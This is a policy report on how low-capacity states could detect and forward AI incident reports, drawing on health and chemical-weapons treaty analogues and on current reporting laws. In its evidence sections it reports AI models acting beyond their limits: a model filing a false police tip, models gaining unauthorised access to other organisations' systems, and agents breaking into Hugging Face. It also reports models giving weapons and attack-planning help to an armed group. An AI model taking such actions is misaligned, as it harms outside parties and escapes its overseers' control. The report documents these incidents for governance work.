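# National focal points for AI incident reporting in low-capacity states

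## What a national focal point is and what one for AI would do

A national focal point is an office that a state designates to send and receive urgent communications under an international arrangement. Nearly every government runs one for disease outbreaks, and a related office for chemical weapons. Some researchers and officials now want states to share reports of dangerous AI failures in a similar way. States could do this through a network of national AI authorities, public bodies that would each receive incident reports at home and pass the serious ones abroad. Whether the network could work depends a good deal on its weakest members, because a state with few specialists might not alert others in time if an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm there.

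Other countries have a stake in the answer because they use the same AI systems. Finlay (2026), writing with Costa Rica's technology minister Paula Bogantes Zamora in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, pointed out that many financial institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers, so one exploited weakness can spread quickly. A fault that surfaces first in a small country may exist wherever the same software is used, but that country's office, which could warn others earliest, may be among the least equipped to do so.

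### Two treaties that already require a national office

The International Health Regulations (2005), or IHR, are a binding agreement among 196 parties on detecting, reporting and containing public health events that could cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system. Each party must have an IHR focal point, which the Regulations define as a national centre "accessible at all times" to WHO. WHO's *National IHR Focal Points* lists the office's three compulsory jobs: notifying WHO of relevant events, answering WHO's questions about events, and passing WHO's messages to the parts of government that need them. Once a state has assessed an event as notifiable, it has 24 hours to tell WHO. The state is responsible for that assessment and can assign it to an agency other than the focal point. The office may therefore do little more than relay messages, relying on other agencies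 for information and on superiors for permission to send it. In 2017 WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points, though about a fifth of the staff chiefly responsible for focal points changed each year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997 and with 193 parties, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its central body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, receives declarations from states and sends inspectors to check them. Article VII obliges each party to designate or establish a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and with other parties. Private companies hold much of the information this office must supply: which plants make or use certain toxic chemicals and their precursors, in what amounts, and what they trade across borders. A National Authority therefore needs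 a law requiring companies to report it.

An IHR focal point reports sudden events, while a CWC National Authority mostly files regular declarations with due dates, although the Convention also has procedures for emergencies. The OPCW therefore knows when a declaration is missing, but WHO cannot tell from the lack of a notification alone whether there was an outbreak. AI incidents would resemble outbreaks in this respect, but they are closer to chemicals in that private companies hold most of the facts. The experience of both networks is relevant to what an AI network could achieve, though neither is an exact parallel.

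### The five steps of a report

A report of an AI incident would have to get through five steps before it did anyone abroad any good:

1. Someone notices the event.
2. Word of it reaches the national authority.
3. The authority recognises that the event matters abroad.
4. The authority is allowed to report it, and willing to.
5. The report arrives in time, and someone acts on it.

In a hypothetical case, a provincial hospital sorts its emergency patients with an AI system bought from a company on another continent. The company is the provider, which builds and supplies the system, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses it. After an update, the system begins to rank patients with sepsis too low. A doctor first has to suspect the software rather than put the errors down to chance. The hospital has to know that a national AI authority exists and have a reason to report to it. An official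 there has to realise that hospitals in other countries run the same update. The official may then need clearance, which is approval from other officials to send the report, and the minister who has to give it may have publicly launched the project. Finally, the report has to reach an office abroad that can press the provider for a fix, or warn other hospitals, in time to help patients.

Losses add up quickly along such a chain. If each of the five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59% of reports would get through; at 70%, about 17% would. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are surely not independent. A state that is short of people at one step is probably short of them at the next, so failures would cluster in the same countries, and the network's average could look respectable even if some members almost never reported.

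*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence when studying rules rather than countries. The paper used ten incidents, several of them well known, to test eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria depended on agreed definitions of harm and on data that somebody already holds, so a threshold that requires data nobody has cannot work, however well it is worded.

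The five steps describe outgoing reports, but an AI focal point would also receive messages, as its health counterpart does. The international body might send it a verification request, a demand that the state confirm or deny an event the body had learned of from another source. The focal point would also receive warnings about failures elsewhere and pass them to domestic hospitals, banks or power companies. A state with few specialists could well benefit more from these warnings than from sending reports, because its own officials might never have traced such failures.

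### Low capacity, and three different reasons for silence

In this report, a low-capacity state is one whose relevant offices lack the staff, expertise, legal powers, equipment or money to carry out a duty the state has accepted. Capacity depends on the task, so a poor country with a well-trained cyber emergency team might handle an AI report better than a rich country that has assigned no one to the job.

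For AI incidents, the category of low-capacity states is unusually wide because many states lack access to the evidence. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a session of a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, Bogantes Zamora said that institutions in the United States produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held roughly 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15%. "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence," she said. By that measure, Norway could be a low-capacity state when investigating an incident requires a foreign company's server logs, however well its ministries work. Bogantes Zamora also noted that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. That figure is weaker evidence about reporting, since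 a country can publish a strategy and still have nobody to receive incident reports.

A state may fail to report an incident because it lacks the means, the legal authority or the will. An office without means has no analyst who can make sense of the event, or no one on duty at night. Money, training and borrowed experts can help. An office without legal authority may have capable staff who cannot compel a provider to release its records, or who need clearance to write to a foreign body. The remedy is a statute or a standing permission, which requires little money but a great deal of political effort. Where the will is missing, officials are able and allowed to report but prefer not to, perhaps because the news would embarrass a minister or frighten off an investor. Training and legislation do little to change this. Someone has to change the state's incentives to report, or find a way for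 the news to get out without the state.

WHO advises governments to set out the focal point's functions in legislation, although the Regulations do not explicitly require this. A committee that reviewed the Regulations after the West African Ebola epidemic asked for focal points to have enough experienced and senior staff, and a mandate that gives those staff access to senior officials in health and other sectors.

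The three causes look much alike from outside because in each case a message goes unanswered. Officials also have reason to blur them, since it is easier to plead a shortage of staff than to admit that a superior said no. A donor who misdiagnoses the cause wastes money, for example by paying to train an office that lacks permission to speak.

### Incidents, serious incidents and near misses

The most widely used vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, property,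 communities or the environment.

This definition is so broad that it includes psychological harm, financial loss and damage to a firm's reputation. Even training a model on proprietary material can qualify if it infringes copyright. No focal point could send all of that abroad. The narrower term "serious AI incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, and the legal thresholds differ.

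They also define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Because the definition depends on capacity, the same failure could be only a serious incident in one country but a disaster in its neighbour. The neighbour would need outside help more and would very likely be less able to call for it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The OECD classes near misses as AI hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts near harms as incidents, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act use the word only for harm that has happened. Two national authorities could therefore disagree about whether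 the same event was an incident. This is a serious gap for a warning network, because a near miss can give warning before anyone is hurt. A near miss also leaves no victim to complain, so a state that learns of trouble mainly through complaints will tend to miss it.

The OECD has since designed a common reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, to complement national rules without replacing them. The form makes reports easier to compare, but it does not oblige any state to submit one. Press coverage is not a reliable substitute for state reports. At the time of the paper, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor found its cases in reputable news outlets, selected partly by web traffic, so it could easily miss a failure covered only by a local paper in a language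 with few speakers.

### No worldwide duty to notify

As of December 2026, no worldwide treaty obliges states to notify an international body, or one another, of AI incidents. The AI Act and a Californian law require certain companies, rather than states, to report serious incidents to public authorities. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but its reporting clause covers only periodic reports on how parties apply the treaty. States would have to report some AI incidents under older rules, as other kinds of event. For example, if someone used a model to help make and release a pathogen, the IHR would cover the outbreak whatever its origin. An AI failure that knocked out a hospital's records or a payment system would trigger no such duty.

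The most likely source of a worldwide duty is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 with nearly 170 states present, but it has not produced one. The co-chairs' summary, as given on the UN digital technology office (ODET) page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging convergence: AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. Bogantes Zamora, who co-led the session on safety, proposed work on "interoperable incident reporting" before the next Dialogue, and in September she and Finlay called for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents, but these remain proposals. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026)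 describes the meeting's expected aim as common understandings on priority areas, which is well short of a treaty.

The states' own statements suggest that a duty to report may be far off. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars found that the statements showed little agreement on human rights or basic principles of governance, and included very little about a forum for risks to peace or security. The recurring theme was access to AI technology and the ability to govern it. Poorer states might therefore be more willing to accept a duty to report if it came with equipment and training.

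Smaller arrangements are further along. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still described it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel could matter a great deal, given where the leading developers are, but it would not oblige a third country to report incidents or give it a contact to report them to. An article in Just Security goes further and proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, with a binding commitment to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. It suggests eight members (the United Kingdom, the United States, the European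 Union, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China), which do not include the states with the fewest specialists.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer many linked bodies to one central regulator, partly because information can then bypass a failure at any single point. A system of national focal points would have only some of that resilience, because each country would have one official channel for reports. If a country's focal point fails to report an incident, the other 190 or so cannot make up for it unless the information reaches them another way.

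A worldwide network of national AI authorities is still a proposal and has no record to study, so the evidence about it has to come by analogy from the networks for health and chemical weapons. The analogy is weakest at the start of the reporting chain. In an outbreak, the affected country's own doctors can take samples from patients in its clinics. After an AI incident, the people harmed may be in one country while the record of what the system did is on a server in another.

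## How evidence of an AI incident would reach a national authority

Evidence of an AI incident tends to be split between two places, whereas in a disease outbreak the clinic has the patients and can take samples. For example, if a hospital's triage software starts ranking sepsis patients too low, the doctors have the patients and the charts, but the provider abroad may have the logs showing which version of the model ran, what data it received and what scores it returned. The fault is hard to see from either place alone, because some patients always do badly and the wrong scores look much like any others. Someone has to compare the charts with the logs before anyone can say that the software contributed to a death.

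A national AI authority could learn of such a case from the foreign provider, from a domestic deployer or public agency, or from an outsider such as a journalist or researcher. Each knows different things about the case, and very few laws require any of them to report it.

### Foreign providers

The provider usually knows the most about the system but the least about the harm. Its logs can show what users asked, how the model responded, what actions it took on other people's websites, and whether customers elsewhere had the same problem. They rarely show what happened to a person afterwards. Some providers have no logs at all because their models are open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the model's internal parameters and deployers can download it and run it on their own machines.

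A small case from Philadelphia shows how much authorities can depend on the provider to learn of an incident. In July 2026 the American developer Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model filled in a form on a police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

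Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this group of cases as "minimal", and the laws discussed below target much more serious harm. But the police department in Philadelphia, a large American city, had the record on its own site the whole time and did not know that an AI model had written it. More analysts would probably not have changed that. On this route, the capacity of the receiving office matters less than whether the company checks its logs, recognises a problem and reports it.

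The company also needs to know whom to contact. Anthropic notified each American agency involved and briefed the White House. If the website had belonged to the police of a country with no AI authority, it is unclear who would have received the message or who would have understood it. A published contact would help somewhat, even if the office had only two staff.

Providers can also overlook incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened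 the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Even with a legal right to such logs, a small national authority could not review them without help.

The victim of an AI incident is sometimes the first to notice it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the break-in came from its own agents, which were built on two of its models and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test. Hugging Face is an AI company, so its staff were unusually well placed to recognise an AI agent. A provincial hospital or a tax office might have recorded the incident as an ordinary break-in, or missed it.

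### What twenty jurisdictions require

Companies made these disclosures while public attention was intense, which an authority can't count on. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the law requires outside the United States and China. General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The twenty jurisdictions include the EU, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, India and Korea. None of them hosts a developer of the most advanced models, so they have to govern models that other countries' companies build.

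Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers read the primary texts of each jurisdiction's laws, regulations, official guidance, strategies and pending bills. They extracted every provision on serious incident reporting and three other subjects. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence, which distinguishes a country without a rule from one nobody examined. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

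A reporting duty, in their scheme, is a chain of four elements:

- an addressee, the body that must receive the report
- a trigger, the event that sets off the duty
- a period within which the report is due
- a consequence for failing to report.

If any one of these is missing, they argue, nobody can enforce the duty in practice.

Schwab and colleagues found 27 operative provisions that require or recommend reporting. Of these, 19 state no consequence for noncompliance and only six set a deadline. Nine address providers, but only three of those are binding and in force, all under EU law. Outside the EU, then, no provider in the jurisdictions studied has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident to anyone. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty at all: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

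The countries on this list are generally not poor. Canada already has an institute that evaluates AI models, and the Emirates have a financial supervisor that could take reports from banks. Both states have the means to collect incident reports, but neither has given these bodies the legal authority to require them.

The study has little direct evidence about the weakest states because it left them out. The researchers picked jurisdictions with some weight in AI markets or diplomacy, and they warn against generalising from the sample. It would be surprising if a state with a handful of government lawyers had a better reporting law than Switzerland, though small states do sometimes copy a neighbour's statute quickly. The researchers coded what texts require, not what people do, so their count can't show whether anyone has ever filed a report under the 27 provisions. They also excluded defence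 and national security rules, and duties triggered only by near misses.

### The European chain, and California's

The EU has the most complete system, with two main reporting routes. One, under Article 55 of the AI Act, covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in effect the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities, according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 55 requires only that they report without undue delay, but a voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within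 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to contact them.

Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI in regulated products or in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. They report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, and that authority must notify the Commission immediately. No other existing arrangement is closer to a network of national focal points for AI incidents. The reporting period starts once the provider knows of the incident and has established that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later. Companies that fail to report risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide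 turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, by 16 months for the listed sensitive uses (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as law in force, but it has little to apply to until the high-risk rules start. The Omnibus also added Article 75(1a), under which a defined class of providers reports directly to the AI Office instead of through member states, on the same deadlines. The Commission originally proposed this kind of central supervision for companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system running on it.

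Some national offices would have been unable to receive those reports anyway. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities under the Act, and many missed the deadline, even though designating an office is one of the easiest steps in the process and their administrations are among the best-funded in the world. The Commission cited such delays when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

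California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report "critical safety incidents", as the law defines them, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents. In China, rules on generative AI and synthetic media require providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that these requirements serve to control information and are not directly tied to catastrophic failures.

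The table sets these duties beside three from India and Korea that reach AI incidents through other areas of law.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Without undue delay | Applies since 2 August 2025 (from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market); Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
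| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
| California, SB 53, imminent danger of death or serious injury | Developers of frontier models | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Binding since 1 January 2026 |
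| India, cyber incident guidance | Organisations that suffer an attack | CERT-In, the national cyber response team | 6 hours | Existing cyber duty, with AI-assisted attacks named in guidance |
| India, intermediary rules | Online platforms and other intermediaries | The appropriate authority | None stated | Binding |
| Korea, financial sector AI guidelines | Financial companies | Financial supervisor | Immediately | Voluntary |

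In the first months of enforcement in Europe, OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Herbosch and Bastians (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They doubt, however, that the Act would oblige companies to report every future incident. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company, and the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be to require a report. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine that AI developers have no clear standard yet for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like a traditional security breach.

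*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission has statutory powers and can threaten large fines, but it still had to ask the companies what had happened in its own territory. Its resources are also modest, with 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A low-capacity state can send the same questions, but a foreign company may have no legal reason to answer them.

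Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires a provider to tell the government of the country where the harm occurred, unless that country is an EU member. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, which a new and understaffed office is unlikely to have done. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Even if a company reported a fault that had surfaced in a hospital in Malawi, regulators in Brussels or California could lawfully keep the report without passing it on, while the hospital went on using the software.

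### Deployers and public agencies at home

The hospital, bank or ministry that uses an AI system is often the first to see something go wrong, such as a misdiagnosis or a stopped benefit payment. Its staff may not realize that software contributed, because a bad outcome can have many other explanations and many AI systems are built into larger products that nobody on site thinks of as AI.

A deployer that suspects the system has reasons to keep quiet. It chose the product, and it may face lawsuits or lose customers. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, observe that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures because of commercial sensitivity and the risk to their reputation. Under the AI Act, a European deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider first, then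 the distributor or importer and the authority. Most deployers elsewhere have no such duty and would naturally call the vendor's help desk. The vendor may well fix the fault, but the report then goes abroad without reaching the national authority.

When a public body deploys the AI system, the incident report may never leave the government. Schwab and colleagues found only two reporting duties that already apply to public bodies. Brazil's courts must report adverse events involving generative AI to another judicial body within 72 hours, and Japan has a reporting rule in its guideline for government purchases of AI. Both keep the record inside the government, where an official who doesn't want to embarrass a minister can choose not to pass it on.

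Countries without a general AI law mostly reuse reporting channels they built for other purposes. Schwab and colleagues counted eight of these, for financial crime, cyber incidents, data protection and health breaches, and online safety. This looks like the obvious way for a low-capacity state to begin, because the regulator already knows the firms and has some power over them, and the firms already know where to send reports.

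A reporting channel borrowed from another purpose keeps its original criteria for what must be reported. If an AI failure involves no leak of personal data, outage or suspicious transaction, there may be no duty to report it, however much harm it does. Agarwal and Nene found this gap in India's telecom, cybersecurity and data protection laws. They give the example of an AI spam filter, like the one Bharti Airtel runs, that blocks legitimate messages by mistake. Customers lose service they have paid for, perhaps including messages they badly need, but nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. A failure of the sepsis software would not meet the criteria either. A medical device regulator might require a report, if the country has one and it counts triage software as a device.

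India has adapted its cyber channel slightly, with CERT-In's guidance now naming AI-assisted attacks among the events that organisations must report. The only binding Indian duty that covers AI more broadly applies to online intermediaries, which must report material involving an offence if another statute already makes that offence reportable. Intermediaries that fail to act lose their legal protection for what users post. India also plans a national AI incident database without the threat of penalties, and a financial-sector committee has recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to firms that disclose. Schwab and colleagues identify this as the only case in which a jurisdiction deliberately left out penalties. Neither Indian scheme has a record yet, so it is unclear whether leniency brings in more reports than fines would.

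Korea is an even clearer example of the odd results of borrowing an existing reporting channel. It has a general AI statute with binding duties on providers, but neither that statute nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting incidents. The only one is in the guidelines that the financial supervisor wrote for its own licensees, and it uses the reporting system those firms already had. A Korean bank should therefore report an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system, but the company that built the model does not have to. The guidelines improve on most other rules by calling for a report when such an incident may occur, not only after it has. A draft notification to cover the most powerful models was out for consultation in the summer of 2026.

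Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told banks and other reporting bodies to file a report through its existing channel when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or deepfakes, so that officials can find the AI cases later. A state with few resources could copy this with little more than a circular to the firms it already supervises.

A bank would report an incident to the central bank, and a hospital would report one to the health ministry. Those agencies would still have to forward the reports for the national AI authority to learn of them. Schwab and colleagues found no instrument in any of the twenty jurisdictions that creates a body to combine reports across providers and sectors. If one failure led to only a few reports about each of several models, or to each of several agencies, nobody would therefore receive them together as a single event.

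### Journalists, researchers and other outsiders

Outsiders have no duty to report incidents, and few authorities are required to consider the reports they make. But outsiders are free from the interests that keep providers and deployers quiet. They can talk to victims, test public products and compare cases from different organisations. They seldom have logs, so they can often show that harm happened but not what the AI contributed.

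Public incident databases contain few incidents from Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculated that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and about 4.2% of the records in the AI Incident Database. The continent has more than 1.5 billion people, close to a fifth of humanity. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, and 4.2% of that would be about 15 for all of Africa.

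The low shares may partly reflect lower use of AI, since a country with few AI systems in its hospitals will have few AI incidents there. Iradukunda argues that poor visibility is the larger cause, because both databases rely on incidents that have become public, and monitoring of AI harm in Africa is badly underdeveloped. The recorded cases support this, as most are deepfakes, scams and fraud, which circulate in public and which fact-checkers look for. Slow or hidden harms, such as a scoring system that wrongly rejects applicants, rarely appear. But deepfakes and scams may also be the most common AI harms in countries where most people encounter AI on a phone.

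The AI Incident Database deliberately scans African news outlets and fact-checking services, and Africa's share of its incidents is about three times Africa's share in the OECD monitor. The two collections differ in scope and definitions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the count depends a good deal on which sources are searched, and that a national authority would be mistaken to take a low count for its own country as reassurance.

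Outsiders have uncovered serious threats as well as scams. A July 2026 report described Boko Haram, the armed group that operates around Lake Chad, making extensive use of leading AI models to plan attacks, work on weapons and avoid detection. According to Iradukunda, the models included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The world learned of this from the report, not from a notification by any state. Each company could have seen at most its own share of the conversations, and the region's governments had no channel through which the companies had to inform them.

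Language may give local observers a further advantage. Iradukunda cites research showing that models are more likely to give dangerous help in languages for which developers had little training data, many of them African. A speaker of Hausa or Kanuri might run into a failure that the developer's own testers never would. At present, that person's obvious options are to report it to the company, a newspaper or a volunteer-run database, and a report to any of these might never reach a government.

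For an office with one or two analysts, this may still be the best of the three routes. Reading the local press, keeping in touch with fact-checkers and answering emails from the public require far fewer resources than analysing logs, and no new powers over foreign companies. The authority would learn about many incidents late and without proof, but it could then ask a provider specific questions, which is easier than asking whether anything has gone wrong lately.

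### Who would receive the report in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

None of these three countries has an operating national AI authority that must receive incident reports. With some of the largest economies and most active technology policies in sub-Saharan Africa, they are still better placed than most of the continent.

Kenya's plans go furthest. Its 2025 national AI strategy commits the government to a reporting channel for AI incidents, though Schwab and colleagues class the channel as not yet existing. A 2026 bill would require providers to assess risks and have a regulator accredit AI auditors, but it was still in committee at the end of July, and Kenya had no binding law on general-purpose AI. Nigeria's only relevant instrument was a 2025 digital economy bill, which was also in committee. The bill would give a regulator similar powers over auditors and require the minister to publish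 a yearly report on compliance. It contains no duty to report serious incidents, so passing it would not create an incident channel.

South Africa's draft AI policy would have set up several watchdogs, including an AI commission, and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. In April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because several of its academic citations appeared to be AI fabrications that the department had missed (Semafor, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*, 2026). Courts in the United States and universities in Europe have made the same mistake, so the episode is weak evidence about South African capacity in particular. The withdrawal left the country with no proposal for an authority. South Africa was also the only one of the twenty where Schwab and colleagues found nothing on any of their four subjects.

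In all three countries, organisations must report breaches of personal data to a data protection regulator, within 72 hours in Kenya and Nigeria and as soon as reasonably possible in South Africa. These channels could also be used to report some AI incidents, with the limits that India's laws show. They would cover an AI system that leaked patient files but not one that ranked the patients wrongly. A foreign provider that wanted to warn Nigeria about a faulty update could today write to the data protection commission, the information technology agency or the cyber response team, but would have to guess which might act on the warning.

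## How an authority decides that an incident must be reported abroad

If a warning about a faulty update reaches the right office in Abuja, an official there still has to decide whether anyone abroad needs to know, probably quickly and with incomplete information. Health officials have had a common written procedure for this decision since 2007. AI officials have some legal definitions, mainly for companies to apply, and a research proposal that its designers have tested on ten incidents.

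### The health procedure

Annex 2 of the IHR is a flowchart with a few pages of explanation. In WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, the flowchart starts from three groups of events:

- A single case of smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) goes to WHO without further assessment.
- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and diseases of regional concern such as dengue always need an assessment, but not always a notification.
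- Any other event of potential international concern also needs an assessment, even if nobody knows its cause.

A 2024 amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU, singles out clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause as an example in the last group. The amendment has applied to most parties since September 2025.

The assessment consists of four questions:

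1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

Officials who answer yes to at least two of the questions must notify WHO. If they answer yes to fewer, they don't notify WHO at that stage, and they reassess the event when they learn more. States should be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours.

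The amended text from WHO breaks the four questions into eleven smaller ones, and a yes to any of these means a yes to the main question it belongs to. For instance, an event counts as serious if the state needs outside help to detect, investigate or control it, perhaps because the state has too few staff or too little laboratory capacity. An office that can't investigate an outbreak therefore already has one of the two yes answers needed for a report. Requests for information from foreign officials or international media may lead to the other, because they count as a sign that travel or trade restrictions could follow.

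Officials who remain unsure can consult WHO under Article 8 of the Regulations without formally notifying it. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019) reports such consultations on 14 events in the Western Pacific between September 2006 and January 2017. The events either did not meet the criteria for notification or came with too little information for officials to tell.

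### Whether offices given the same event agree

A common procedure is of limited use if each office applies it differently. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) invited 193 focal points to assess ten short fictional scenarios, and 142 did. The scenarios included a case of wild polio, arsenic in drinking water and injuries from an accidental explosion. Seven international experts assessed the same scenarios separately, and an answer became the standard if at least five of them gave it. Five scenarios were judged notifiable and four were not. Fewer than five experts agreed on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease.

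Sensitivity here is the share of notifiable events that an office identifies, and specificity is the share of other events that it correctly judges not notifiable. The median office identified four of the five notifiable events but correctly ruled out only two of the other four. Between 76% and 91% of offices agreed with the experts on each notifiable event. Only 42% to 60% agreed with them on each of the other events, which is about what random guessing would produce.

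Offices tended to agree when common sense was enough. They disagreed about a moderate rise in dengue, because nobody had told them how large a rise had to be to qualify as serious. They also disagreed about whether bacteria that resist every antibiotic still count as unexpected when resistance is rising everywhere.

Sixty-four percent of offices overrode the rule about two yes answers at least once, and overrides occurred in 15% of all assessments. This seems to have done little harm. If every office had applied the rule strictly to its own answers, median specificity would have fallen to 25%, with no significant gain in sensitivity.

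The polio result is more worrying. Wild polio is on the list of diseases that must be notified without an assessment, yet at least 9% of offices did not conclude that they had to notify it. Offices also had to answer the four questions for polio in the survey, which may have confused some of them.

The offices' scores varied with national income and with how often they used Annex 2, but the two factors together explained only 15% of the variation, which is mildly encouraging for poorer states. However, the survey did not test much of what makes an office weak, because every office received a tidy summary of the facts and did not have to consult a minister. Some offices may also have given the answer that looked more dutiful.

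*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested Annex 2 itself. One investigator applied its four questions to 175 real events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. Annex 2 would have flagged 44 of the 46 that were, a sensitivity of about 96%. It would also have flagged 80 of the 129 that were not, a specificity of 38%, so only 44 of its 124 flags would have been correct. The investigator's answers on seriousness matched the experts' only half the time, compared with 96% for travel and trade restrictions.

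Both research teams thought that WHO could tolerate this many false alarms as long as it received few notifications. An AI network might receive too many notifications to do the same.

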